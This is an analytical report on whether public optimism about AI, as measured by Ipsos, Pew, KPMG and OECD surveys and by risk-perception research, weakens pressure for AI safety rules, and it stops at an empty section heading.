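# Does public optimism about AI weaken domestic pressure for safety measures?

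## The question and how public optimism is measured

Public attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) vary widely between countries. One of the sharpest contrasts is between China and the United States, whose companies build most of the leading AI models. In spring 2026, 83% of Chinese respondents told the polling company Ipsos that products and services using AI excite them, compared with 33% of Americans. In China, 40% said they were nervous about them, compared with 64% in the United States.

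In a May 2026 essay for Asterisk, Zilan Qian describes a common view of this gap, in which Chinese techno-optimism lets AI spread quickly while Western anxiety holds it back. If that view is right, optimistic publics may also put less pressure on their governments to require testing before release and strict limits on use, and may be more patient after accidents. A government that faces no such pressure at home would also have less reason to accept limits in an international agreement. But public opinion doesn't automatically become law, and the surveys that measure it are harder to interpret than they first appear.

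### From a feeling to a rule

The claim that optimism weakens safety rules is really a claim about a chain with five links:

1. Feeling about AI. People find the technology exciting, worrying, both or neither.
2. Demand for safety measures. The feeling affects how much protection people want. Safety measures are binding or official steps to prevent harm from AI, such as testing, licensing, disclosure, incident reporting and limits on use.
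3. Public pressure. Demand turns into pressure only when officials pay a price for ignoring it, through votes, protest, complaints or lost trust.
4. Rules. Officials answer the pressure by writing, tightening or enforcing safety measures.
5. Deployment and reactions to accidents. The rules, or their absence, affect how fast companies put AI into use and what happens when it fails.

Any step in this chain can fail. Someone who loves a chatbot may still want an independent body to test it, much as frequent flyers want inspectors to check aircraft. A large majority may want testing but never raise it with a politician. Whether they do depends on salience, which is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. A voter can favor strict AI licensing and still choose a candidate based on rents and hospital waiting times. Officials can also ignore real pressure or write strict rules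 that no voter asked for, and companies can rush or hold back for commercial reasons.

Comparing countries' public optimism about AI with their AI policies proves little about whether optimism affects policy. China and the United States differ in optimism, but also in political system, industrial policy and recent economic history, any of which could explain a difference in how they govern AI.

### Excitement and nervousness are two scales

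AI optimism means agreeing in a survey either that AI excites the respondent or that it brings more benefits than drawbacks. A person could easily agree with only one of these statements, for example by seeing more benefits than drawbacks in AI without being excited by it. Nervousness means agreeing that AI products make the respondent nervous.

The most recent large international source is Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), the fifth round of the company's yearly AI Monitor. Ipsos surveyed 23,532 adults in 32 countries between March 20 and April 3, 2026. It asked about excitement and nervousness separately, so a respondent could agree that AI products cause both. The Pew Research Center instead used a single question in its 25-country survey of spring 2025, asking whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited,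 or equally concerned and excited (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, *How People Around the World View AI*, 2025).

| Country | Excited, % (Ipsos, 2026) | Nervous, % (Ipsos, 2026) | More excited, % (Poushter and colleagues, 2025) | Equally both, % (Poushter and colleagues, 2025) | More concerned, % (Poushter and colleagues, 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 83 | 40 | no survey | no survey | no survey |
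| India | 79 | 63 | 16 | 39 | 19 |
| South Korea | 74 | 40 | 22 | 61 | 16 |
| Japan | 47 | 31 | 16 | 55 | 28 |
| Germany | 37 | 41 | 17 | 53 | 29 |
| Britain | 29 | 62 | 13 | 46 | 39 |
| United States | 33 | 64 | 10 | 38 | 50 |

India and Japan show why a single scale from pessimism to optimism is inadequate. In India, 79% of respondents are excited and 63% are nervous, so at least 42% must have agreed with both statements. In Japan, 47% are excited and 31% are nervous, so at least 22% agreed with neither. An index that subtracts nervousness from excitement would score both countries at plus 16, even though Indians are much more likely to report each feeling.

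Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compendium of data about AI, draws on the earlier Ipsos rounds to show that by 2025 the global share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks had risen, along with the share who felt nervous. In the 2026 round, Ipsos found almost equal numbers of excited and nervous people across all its countries, and noted that they are often the same people.

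This matters for the second link of the chain. If demand for safety measures depends on excitement, it should be similar in China and India. If it depends on nervousness, demand in China should be closer to that in Germany, where 41% are nervous, and demand in India closer to that in Britain.

### What changes when the question changes

Pew's results look far less optimistic than those of Ipsos. Israel had the highest share of adults who described themselves as mainly excited, at 29%. Across the 25 countries, the medians were 16% mainly excited, 34% mainly concerned and 42% equally excited and concerned. China, the most enthusiastic country in the table, was not among the 25, so Pew's figures can't be used to check the 83%.

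Much of the difference between the Ipsos and Pew surveys comes from Pew's middle answer, "equally concerned and excited". South Korea is rich and highly connected, so Ipsos's online survey and Pew's telephone survey should reach fairly similar people there. Yet 74% of South Koreans told Ipsos that AI products excite them, and only 22% told Pew that they were more excited than concerned. The rest of the excited people are probably among the 61% who gave Pew the middle answer, the highest share in any country. The surveys also ran a year apart, and Ipsos asked about AI products while Pew asked about AI in daily life, but a 52-point gap seems too large for either difference to explain.

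Pew's middle answer is ambiguous because it suits both people who feel a great deal of excitement and worry and people who feel hardly any of either. In Germany 53% chose it, although only 37% were excited when Ipsos asked about excitement alone. Pew's question measures which feeling is stronger, while Ipsos's questions measure whether each feeling is present. Both are useful for studying public pressure, because a person whose excitement and worry are evenly matched may be open to persuasion after an accident.

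American data show how far the choice of question can move a result within one country. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys with random samples. When Pew repeated its question to Americans in June 2026, 9% were mainly excited, 52% mainly concerned, and 37% took the middle answer. Gallup also offered a middle answer and also found 9% on the positive side. Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more good or more harm, and there the positive share was 34%, against 55% who expected more harm. So the optimistic share of Americans is about one in eleven or about one in three, depending on the question. The direction is the same in all five surveys, though, and it has strengthened. In 2021 concerned Americans outnumbered excited ones by about two to one on Pew's question, and by 2026 the ratio was more than five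 to one. (Pew described AI slightly differently in 2021, so the trend is not perfectly clean.)

International comparisons are less settled. In September 2026, Gallup and Pew each published results from 37 countries, with opposite headlines. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that Gallup found more optimism than concern overall, but high levels of worry in Western countries. Positive feelings outnumbered negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries, according to *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026). *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports that Pew's newer survey found pessimism about jobs and inequality, and growing concern in some places. These findings are compatible, since people may like AI in general and still expect it to eliminate jobs. The surveys also agree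 on geography, as Pew found concern especially widespread in high-income countries.

### Who answers, and how freely

Ipsos relies mainly on online panels, whose members sign up to take surveys. In poorer countries, these panels are more urban and educated than the population as a whole. Pew's data suggest that this makes the public there look more optimistic about AI than it is. People who are online almost constantly are more likely than others to be mainly excited about AI, and people with less education tend to be more concerned. In Greece, 52% of those who go online less often were mainly concerned, compared with 20% of those who are online almost constantly.

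This matters most in India. Pew interviewed people there face to face and found that 14% had heard or read a lot about AI, 32% a little and 35% nothing at all, while the rest gave no answer. On the question about excitement and concern, 26% gave no answer, and only about 22% of those who did answer were mainly excited. The Ipsos figure of 79% is better read as the mood of internet-connected, mostly urban Indians. Their opinions may well reach officials first, but they are only part of the electorate.

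Low awareness also makes it hard to ask everyone the same questions. Gallup is trying to measure attitudes to AI in more than 140 countries in its 2026 World Poll. Lau and Nugroho explain in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that a question that is clear and relevant in one country can confuse people in another.

People also differ in how readily they agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them, a habit survey researchers call acquiescence. This habit would raise both excitement and nervousness, as in India, while a reserved style of answering would lower both, as in Japan. The contrast between the two countries is therefore weaker evidence that excitement and nervousness are separate scales than it first appears. South Korea and Germany make a better test. Their nervousness is almost identical, at 40% and 41%, but South Koreans are twice as likely to be excited,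 a difference that a general habit of agreeing could not produce.

Careless answers also distort polls that use panels anyone can join, which is why Roser left such polls out of his comparison. In an extreme example he gives, 20% of Americans under 30 in one of these polls agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% when Pew asked the same question of a randomly recruited panel.

Censorship raises a different doubt about the Chinese figures. The Chinese state promotes AI as a national project, and respondents who aren't sure who will see their answers may prefer to sound supportive. It is hard to say how much this adds to the 83%, but there are reasons to think it doesn't explain all of it. The question is about consumer products, a fairly safe subject, and 40% of Chinese respondents said these products make them nervous. The state has itself warned citizens about the security risks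 of one popular AI agent, so voicing worry about AI isn't in itself disloyal. One way to measure the effect is a list experiment, in which respondents report only how many statements on a list they agree with, and a random half see the list with a sensitive statement added. The difference between the two groups' average counts gives the share who agree with that statement, without anyone having to reveal their own answer.

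Wherever it is asked, a question about "products and services using AI" brings to mind phones, translation and shopping, so the answers are weak evidence of how people view severe risks. In September 2026 Quinnipiac asked Americans how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Roser reports that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. The wording encourages people to express concern, and "somewhat" may include some passing unease. Still, people can enjoy AI products and take that danger seriously, and a government considering limits on the most powerful models would learn more from their views on the danger than from their views on the products.

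### Enthusiasm or fear of falling behind

Qian argues that much of what looks like Chinese optimism may be a fear of missing out on a change that people regard as unstoppable. This objection would stand even if every sample were perfect and every answer honest.

The argument starts in the 1990s, when China exposed its state enterprises to market competition. By the end of 1999, more than 24 million state-sector workers had lost their jobs. These losses were concentrated in the industrial northeast, while the Pearl River Delta in the south grew rich. Because fortunes diverged so quickly, many people blamed the losers for failing to adapt, and official language reinforced the idea that history moves in one direction and individuals must keep up. The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls the result a "last bus" mentality, the belief that whoever misses this opportunity has missed everything. Qian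 traces it through the rush to learn English around 2000, the later rush into computer science, and the more than 250,000 people who paid for basic AI courses in 2023. In 2026, crowds queued outside technology companies to have engineers install the AI agent OpenClaw on their phones, despite the official warnings.

Standard survey questions can't detect this motive. A worker who fears becoming obsolete can truthfully say that she trusts AI, is willing to accept it and thinks it has more benefits than drawbacks. Qian points to survey results in which 95% of Chinese respondents were willing to accept AI while 49% believed it would replace jobs. The questions also don't separate AI's effects on the country from its effects on the respondent, who may think AI is good for China but expect to suffer from it personally.

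The evidence for this is historical and interpretive, and Qian accepts that some of the enthusiasm is genuine, particularly among people who prospered in the earlier transformation. Her criticism is strong against questions about benefits, trust and acceptance, but weaker against the Ipsos question about excitement, which asks for a feeling. Even so, people rushing to avoid being left behind are presumably excited too.

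A survey could separate enthusiasm for AI from fear of being left behind by asking, "If nobody lost a job, a school place or a customer by doing without AI, would you still want more of it in your life?" Enthusiasts would say yes, but people who adopt AI out of fear would no longer have a reason to want it. A pollster could ask a random half of the sample this question and the other half the same question without the condition. The difference in support would give a rough estimate of how much optimism comes from fear. A second question could ask whether AI should advance faster, slower or at its present pace if the same pace applied to everyone, at home and abroad. Some respondents will find these conditions hard to imagine, especially those who think AI is inevitable.

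The answers would bear directly on demand for safety measures. People who adopt AI out of fear might welcome rules that slow everyone down but resist rules that slow only them or their country. People who think nobody can steer the technology may not ask for rules, even if it makes them nervous.

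## The view that enthusiasm lowers demand for safeguards

The simplest reason to expect optimism to weaken safety rules is that people who like a technology tend to think it is safe, and people who think it is safe have little reason to ask for protection. Engineers and psychologists have studied the first half of that claim since the late 1960s. Their work is the best support for this view, but almost none of it concerns AI, and most of it doesn't cover what laws people want.

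### Benefits, choice and accepted risk

In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to work out how much risk society accepts from people's behavior rather than their answers to pollsters. He used accident records to estimate the risk of death from activities such as driving, flying and mining, and compared each risk with the activity's monetary benefit. This method, known as revealed preferences, assumes that people have accepted the risks they have long lived with.

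Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, summarized and checked Starr's main results. Starr found that people seemed willing to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. The risk they accepted also rose with roughly the third power of the benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit could carry about eight times the risk. Starr also counted imagined benefits. If this is right, a public that expects great things from AI would tolerate much more danger from it, even if the benefits never arrived.

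Starr's exact numbers didn't hold up when Otway and Cohen fitted curves to his data. They found that risk rose with the 1.8th power of the benefit for voluntary activities and about the sixth power for involuntary ones. The involuntary curve rested on three usable points, and the yearly benefit of electricity could be $1,000 or $100 per person, depending on how it was calculated. Otway and Cohen concluded that a simple mathematical law was unlikely, although they had no doubt that some relationship exists. People may also put up with a risk because they don't know about it or can't refuse it, so accident records are a poor guide to what they would demand if they had the choice.

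Starr's argument is harder to apply to AI because people don't choose all of the risks AI poses to them. They choose to open a chatbot, but they rarely choose whether an employer uses AI to screen their job application or a criminal uses it to write malware. Many safety measures address these imposed risks. By Starr's reasoning, people should tolerate such risks far less, however much they enjoy AI products.

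### Dread and strict regulation

In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues instead asked people directly. Members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands judged 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. They rated each one's risk or benefit, decided whether its current risk was acceptable, and scored it on nine scales, such as how new the risk was and whether people chose it. Two underlying dimensions explained most of the pattern in these scores. "Dread risk" was high for hazards that seemed catastrophic, fatal and instinctively frightening. "Unknown risk" was high for those that were new, involuntary, slow to show their effects and poorly understood.

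In a 1987 article in *Science*, Slovic reported that the more people dreaded a hazard, the more they wanted its risks reduced and the stricter the regulation they wanted. This is the closest the early research comes to the claim about AI. If enthusiasm makes people dread a technology less, it should also make them less keen on strict rules for it.

*What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the 1978 study online with a small but more varied group of Americans. The ranking of the 30 risks had barely changed, and the same two dimensions appeared, though dread had become more influential. Nuclear power ranked second for risk, behind handguns.

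However, Slovic's finding is about differences between hazards, while the claim about optimism is about differences between people. The public may want stricter rules for nuclear power than for bicycles, but we can't infer from this whether someone who likes nuclear power wants weaker rules for it than someone who hates it. Dread is also closer to nervousness than to a lack of excitement, so excitement would lower demand for safeguards only if it made people less afraid. Many Indians in the Ipsos survey were both excited and nervous.

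### How liking something makes it seem safer

The affect heuristic offers an explanation of how that could happen. A heuristic is a mental shortcut, and affect is the psychologists' word for a feeling that something is good or bad. The shortcut works like this:

1. The name of a technology brings up images and memories that carry good or bad feelings.
2. The person consults the overall feeling, because this is quicker than weighing evidence.
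3. Asked about benefits, a person with a good feeling gives a high rating.
4. Asked about risks, the same person uses the same feeling to give a low rating, perhaps without knowing anything about the risks.

In the real world, riskier things should tend to be more beneficial, since people usually ban or abandon things that are both dangerous and useless. Yet in many studies, the riskier people thought something was, the less beneficial they rated it. Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, found that this pattern was linked to a person's overall evaluation of the technology. But their subjects could have produced the same pattern without relying on a feeling, by subtracting the risks from the benefits and reporting the net result on both scales.

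*The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) reports two experiments designed to tell these explanations apart. The first used time pressure, on the theory that people in a hurry rely more on shortcuts. Fifty-four psychology students in Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, including cars, pesticides and mobile phones. About half had 5.2 seconds per item, with an on-screen countdown, and the rest had no time limit. For each item, the researchers calculated the correlation between risk and benefit ratings across students. The average was −0.12 without the time limit and −0.37 with it. For alcoholic drinks, the correlations were 0.07 and −0.71.

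Among unhurried students, the correlation was weak, at −0.12, and only two of the 23 items showed a statistically significant negative correlation. One of these, mobile phones (−0.44), may be the item most like a consumer AI product. People taking an online poll probably answer more like the hurried students, since few spend long on any one question. If so, the link between liking AI and thinking it safe would be stronger in polls than it would be if the same people had reflected first.

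In the second experiment, 219 students in Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short passage about each, and rated them again. Each passage covered only risks or only benefits. The one on nuclear power's high benefits, for example, described how nuclear power reduces dependence on imported oil and could meet growing demand for electricity, but didn't mention accidents or waste. If people judged risks and benefits separately, a passage about benefits should not have changed their risk ratings.

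In general, the risk and benefit ratings changed as the affect heuristic predicts. After reading that nuclear power had a good safety record, students lowered their average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale and raised their average benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02. Individual responses were much less consistent. The passages shifted the rating they targeted only half the time. In those cases, the other rating moved in the predicted direction 45% of the time and in the opposite direction 23% of the time.

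*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated the second experiment with 1,552 Americans and Britons, using a preregistered analysis plan. Across the 12 combinations of message and technology, the passages' effects on the two ratings correlated at −0.87 in the American sample and −0.84 in the British one, compared with −0.75 in the original. These correlations look very strong partly because they compare group results, which hide the variation between individuals. The average shifts in the rating that each passage did not address are a better guide to the size of the effect.

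| Message of the passage | Rating it left out | Predicted change | Average change, in points on a ten-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits are high | Risk | Down | −0.62 |
| Benefits are low | Risk | Up | −0.14 |
| Risks are high | Benefit | Down | −1.01 |
| Risks are low | Benefit | Up | +0.74 |

Praising a technology's benefits made it seem somewhat safer, but playing them down didn't make it seem more dangerous. If AI works the same way, impressive products could lower people's estimates of its risks, while disappointing ones would not raise them again.

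Efendic and colleagues caution that neither their study nor the original shows that feelings cause the effect. People may simply read "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good". That would be a problem for the view that optimism weakens safety rules, because people who only use words loosely on a rating scale are less likely to change what they want from the law than people who feel safer.

People can also see something as both useful and dangerous. In Fox-Glassman and Weber's study, one group rated risks and a separate group rated benefits, so no one person's feelings could influence both ratings. The average risk and benefit ratings they report for the 30 activities have a correlation of about 0.06, which is practically zero. Surgery, police work and nuclear power all scored well above average on both.

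### From a useful chatbot to a bill that fails

A teacher might use a chatbot to draft worksheets, save several hours a week and enjoy using it. When a pollster asks how risky AI is, she thinks of the worksheets and answers 3 out of 10, while a colleague who has never used the chatbot answers 5. Her experience is good evidence that the chatbot can write worksheets, but almost no evidence about whether the underlying model could help someone break into a hospital's computers. Through the affect heuristic, her good feeling about the chatbot lowers her estimate of that risk too.

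Now suppose her state legislature is considering a bill to require independent testing of AI companies' most powerful models before release. She has no objection, but the danger seems remote, so she doesn't read about the bill, write to her representative or ask candidates where they stand. The representative hears from companies that testing would be slow and expensive, hears nothing from voters like her, and lets the bill die. A poll might have counted the teacher as a supporter, but her optimism left her with no reason to press her representative to act.

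The experiments support the first step of this story, that liking the chatbot lowers her estimate of the risk. Her drop from 5 to 3 is larger than the average shifts in the replication, although years of pleasant use could plausibly change her estimate more than a single paragraph of text would. None of these psychologists observed political behavior, so the rest of the story is an inference.

### Campaigners and accelerationists

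Some advocates of stronger AI rules base their strategy on similar reasoning. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that concern about AI must become more prominent before policy will change. In their account, the public broadly favors strong regulation but ranks AI below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment. When voters give an issue so little weight, officials and organized interests decide the outcome, and in the United States the technology lobby is powerful. Trippenbach and colleagues therefore say that campaigners need to create "policy demand", meaning pressure from many constituencies that gives policymakers a reason to act.

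The argument draws on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Only 31% of respondents were confident that AI would benefit humanity, and optimism was concentrated among men and the better off. Trippenbach and colleagues also tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, who repeatedly picked the most and least compelling messages from sets of four. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about human extinction did worst.

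This kind of test ranks messages against each other, so even the top-ranked message may not persuade many people to act. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs, but they rarely connected the threat from AI with politics and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. Concern about AI may therefore be necessary for public pressure but not sufficient.

One finding from the same survey fits poorly with the view that enthusiasm lowers demand for safeguards. The researchers sorted respondents into 20 groups and singled out one that they call "Tech-Positive Urbanites". Members of this group use AI avidly and are more willing than average to trust it with their finances, but they are also very worried about it and join protests much more often than other people. The researchers estimate that the group includes about 20 million people across the five countries, so enthusiasm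 and pressure can coexist on a large scale. However, they chose to highlight this group because its members were worried and politically active, so the finding doesn't show that enthusiasts are usually like this.

People who want AI to advance faster often agree that public optimism weakens demand for safeguards, but they welcome this effect. In his 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", the American investor Marc Andreessen argued that slowing AI down would cause deaths, and he attacked talk of existential risk and precaution as part of a long campaign to demoralize society. The common account of China that Qian describes, in which techno-optimism lets AI spread quickly, is similar. On this view, an unworried public is an advantage because it gives governments less reason to restrain companies.

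### Perceived risk and the demand for a law

The main objection to this view is that the experiments measure how risky or beneficial something seems, which doesn't establish whether people want a law. Research on attitudes to AI has much the same gap. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes. The largest group, 99 studies, dealt with general perceptions of AI or trust in it, while only 17 dealt with ethics and governance, a category that includes theoretical work. The review defines acceptance as willingness to use AI, but people who are willing to use it may also want it inspected.

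The older risk research has a partial answer. Participants in the 1978 study and its replication rated risks and also decided whether each one was too high. They read in the instructions that an unacceptably high risk called for "serious action, such as legislation to restrict its practice", so people who marked something "too risky" at least had been told that this meant supporting a law or something equally serious. But the researchers supplied that connection, and nobody had to choose a particular law or accept its drawbacks.

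A deeper problem is that people may rate a risk as low because they believe safeguards are in place. In the nuclear power experiment, the passage that made nuclear power seem safer told students that its risks were low partly because the federal government monitored and regulated the industry heavily, with inspectors at every plant. A student who rated the risk lower after reading this had no obvious reason to want fewer inspectors. Similarly, some people may feel relaxed about AI because they believe someone is already checking it, and they might be angry to learn that these safety measures don't exist.

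Support for a rule also depends on what the individual would lose under it. Testing before release would take almost nothing away from the teacher, so even a small worry could be enough for her to support it. A ban on chatbots in schools would take away something she values. Enthusiasm should therefore reduce support for limits on use much more than support for testing or incident reporting, and a survey with questions only about "regulation" would not show the difference. A conjoint experiment, in which people choose between proposals whose features vary at random, can estimate support for each measure separately, and researchers have run one on AI in seven countries.

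## The view that people can welcome AI and still want rules

Few people object to medicines on the grounds that a regulator has to approve them. Patients can't test a drug themselves, so they are more willing to take it if someone competent has. Passengers board planes for much the same reason. Some people expect AI to work this way too, with rules making the public more willing to use it.

One view is that people can be hopeful about AI and still want safeguards. If so, an optimistic public could press for rules as hard as an anxious one.

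The other claim is that people are optimistic because they trust someone to keep the technology safe. This reverses the usual argument, that people like AI first and then stop worrying about rules. If the claim is right, safety rules help to create optimism, and scrapping them would eventually destroy it. Even if it is wrong, people can welcome AI and still want rules, since someone might love chatbots for their own sake and want them tested anyway.

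### Hope alongside worry

The widest evidence comes from *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a report on a survey for the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG. Between November 2024 and January 2025, 48,340 people in 47 countries filled in an online questionnaire. According to Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, 68% felt optimistic about AI and 61% felt worried, so at least 29% felt both.

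Most respondents also said safeguards would make them trust AI systems more. If laws or policies governed the responsible use of an AI system, 84% would be more willing to trust it. The same share wanted humans to be able to override it, and 74% would trust it more if an independent third party vouched for it.

These questions were easy to agree with because respondents didn't have to give up a product or pay for an inspector. The answers show that few people think safeguards would spoil AI, which makes it plausible that people can welcome AI and still want rules. They don't show that enthusiasts want rules as much as other people do. The finding that 70% said AI needs regulation covers the whole sample, and showing equal support would require comparing the two groups' answers to the same question about a specific rule.

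### Trust in one's own government

Testing the causal claim requires measuring whether people think someone is keeping AI safe. In 2025 Ipsos asked people in 30 countries whether they trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. Stanford HAI reports that an average of 54% did. Trust was highest in Singapore (81%), followed by Indonesia (76%), Malaysia (73%) and Thailand (70%), and lowest in the United States (31%).

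Ipsos has observed that people are more nervous where this trust is low, as the claim predicts. The table compares trust with the feelings Ipsos measured a year later and with the share of people in the KPMG survey who thought existing laws and safeguards were adequate.

| Country | Trust own government to regulate AI, % (Ipsos, 2025) | Consider laws and safeguards adequate, % (Gillespie and colleagues) | Excited, % (Ipsos, 2026) | Nervous, % (Ipsos, 2026) |
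|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | no figure | 69 | 83 | 40 |
| India | 65 | 73 | 79 | 63 |
| Germany | 49 | 33 | 37 | 41 |
| South Korea | 46 | 37 | 74 | 40 |
| Britain | 39 | 33 | 29 | 62 |
| Japan | 32 | 23 | 47 | 31 |
| United States | 31 | 29 | 33 | 64 |

Britain and the United States fit Ipsos's observation, with little trust and a lot of nervousness. Japan is an exception, because its people trust their government almost as little as Americans do but are only half as likely to be nervous. India is an exception in the other direction, with high trust and high nervousness. Across the six countries with complete figures, trust has a correlation of about 0.7 with excitement but only 0.2 with nervousness, and Ipsos's observation implies that the second correlation should be negative. Six countries are too few for a firm conclusion.

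Japan's reserved style of answering may explain part of this result, but probably not all of it. In the KPMG survey, 27% of Japanese respondents were neutral about whether AI laws and safeguards were adequate, compared with 19% overall, but another 50% disagreed that they were. Many Japanese people seem to think the rules are poor without being nervous about AI. One possible reason is that they don't see AI as a threat to jobs, so they may not need a regulator to reassure them. Stanford HAI reports that more than 60% of Japanese respondents in another survey expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminates, while 67% of Americans expected it to eliminate jobs.

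The American figure also varies by pollster. In Pew's spring 2025 survey, 44% of Americans trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively and 47% did not, compared with 31% who expressed trust in the Ipsos survey.

### Does confidence in safeguards cause optimism?

Comparing individuals gives the claim stronger support. In the KPMG survey, 43% of people considered the laws and safeguards around AI adequate (37% in advanced economies and 55% in emerging ones). People who considered them adequate were also much more likely to trust AI, with a correlation of 0.67.

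Gillespie and colleagues then built a statistical model to compare four possible influences on trust in AI. Confidence in safeguards and institutions scored 0.62, expected benefits 0.23, knowledge of AI 0.11 and perceived risks −0.08, where numbers further from zero mean a stronger relationship. Taken at face value, these scores mean that people's trust in AI depends far more on their confidence in safeguards and institutions than on how dangerous they think AI is.

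There are two problems with reading the model this way. The factor with the largest influence on trust in AI combines the belief that laws are adequate with confidence that organizations, including big technology companies, will use AI in the public interest. Confidence in the companies that make AI is already close to trust in AI, so a strong relationship between the two isn't surprising. Confidence in the companies also isn't the same as faith in a regulator, since someone who trusts the companies may see little need for one.

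The direction of the effect is also uncertain, because everyone answered all the questions in one sitting and the researchers chose the direction of the arrows in the model. The affect heuristic could produce the same correlation with the effect running the other way. A person who likes AI might rate the laws around it as adequate without knowing anything about them.

Changes over time provide a rough check. In the 17 countries the researchers surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the share of people who thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks fell from 50% to 41%. In India it fell from 72% to 55%. The average rating of laws and safeguards did not change, although fewer people called them adequate in nine countries, most noticeably Germany. Something other than confidence in the rules must therefore have caused most of the loss of optimism. It may have been experience with ChatGPT and similar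 products, which spread between the two surveys.

The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) finds the same link among individuals and shows where it does not hold. It uses a 2025 survey of the organization's member countries, most of them rich democracies. Respondents said how confident they were that government use of AI would meet six expectations, such as cutting costs, protecting personal data and treating people fairly. On average, 35% were not confident about any of them. Confidence that the government would regulate new technologies appropriately was by far the best predictor of optimism. The analysis included every aspect of public governance in the survey, so the researchers did not pick only the ones that suited the theory.

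However, the OECD found that people who trust their government are more optimistic about its use of AI, while countries with high trust are not necessarily more optimistic. In Norway, for example, most people in the KPMG survey had at least moderate confidence in their government to use AI for the public good, but more than 40% in the OECD survey thought it would meet none of the six expectations. Trust could therefore explain why some Norwegians are more hopeful than others without explaining why people in China are more hopeful than people in the United States.

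An experiment is the best way to test whether safeguards make people more optimistic about AI, and Biały and colleagues describe one that Kleizen and colleagues ran in Belgium in 2023. Telling people about ethical safeguards in government AI projects had little effect on their trust in the projects or their support for them. Their existing trust in government and in AI, and their worries about privacy, predicted their answers much better. The experiment suggests that governments can't produce optimism quickly by announcing rules. It doesn't rule out a slower effect, because reading about safeguards for a few minutes is different from living with a competent regulator for decades.

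### Growth, science and political regime

If trust in regulators doesn't explain the differences between countries, the hope of higher incomes might. In the KPMG survey, 57% of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced ones, and differences in age and education didn't account for the gap. Melbourne Business School suggests that people in emerging economies have more to gain, and so see AI as a way to speed up growth and improve their lives.

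In Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, the countries most excited about AI tend to be those most convinced that it will help their economies, such as Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia. These three also rank near the top for trust in government, so it is hard to tell whether their excitement comes from economic expectations or from that trust. Singapore is rich and leads the trust ranking, so a country doesn't have to be poor to have this kind of trust.

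Another possible explanation is a general faith in progress. *Conditional Values* (2026) finds that favorable views of AI depend mainly on optimism about science, and less on trust in other people and in business. Confidence in political leaders doesn't always follow the same pattern as confidence in business. On this account, people may like AI and trust its regulators because they think highly of experts in general.

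Political regime is the explanation that matters most for public pressure. *Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025), a working paper from the KRTK research center in Budapest, tested whether people in less democratic countries are more favorable to AI. It compared average answers from the 47 countries in the KPMG survey with the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which scores countries from 0 to 10. The answers covered how far people accept AI, how trustworthy they think it is, and how willing they are to trust it.

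The table gives the estimated change in each outcome when the democracy score rises by one point, first with no controls and then with controls for income per person, age, sex, education and AI literacy. AI literacy means how much people said they knew about AI, how well they could use it and whether they had received training.

| Outcome | Democracy score alone | With all controls | With all controls, without China, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the UAE |
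|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of AI | −0.133 | −0.046 | −0.068 |
| Perceived trustworthiness | −0.173 | −0.068 | −0.098 |
| Trust in AI | −0.179 | −0.044 (not significant) | −0.076 (weakly significant) |

More democratic countries are less favorable to AI on every measure. Adding all the controls shrinks this relationship by more than half and leaves a modest one. A country five points higher on the democracy index then scores about 0.2 to 0.3 points lower on a seven-point scale. Removing four of the least democratic countries makes the estimates larger, so those countries alone don't explain the pattern. The pattern also holds when the researchers use democracy scores from 2017, before the AI boom, or two other democracy indices.

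Differences in democracy also account for part of the enthusiasm in emerging economies. Without any controls, these countries score 0.51 points higher on acceptance of AI than advanced ones. Controlling for the democracy score reduces the gap to 0.34. Kiss and Rosa-García suggest that people who live with opaque decisions may get used to them, defer more to authority or come to defend the institutions they have, but they did not test any of these explanations. People may also be more careful about criticizing a national project in countries where the state punishes dissent.

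The paper warns that its results are correlations, and that a sample of 47 countries limits how many controls the model can include. The full model already has 11 explanatory variables. Self-reported AI literacy is also a problematic control, because enthusiasts probably learn more about AI and rate their own skill more highly. The true relationship could be stronger or weaker than estimated.

Comparisons between countries could mislead. Officials in undemocratic countries face fewer consequences for ignoring the public. If people there are also more favorable to AI, optimism and weak public pressure will appear together across countries, even if optimism has no effect on what people demand.

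### Rules that exist only on paper

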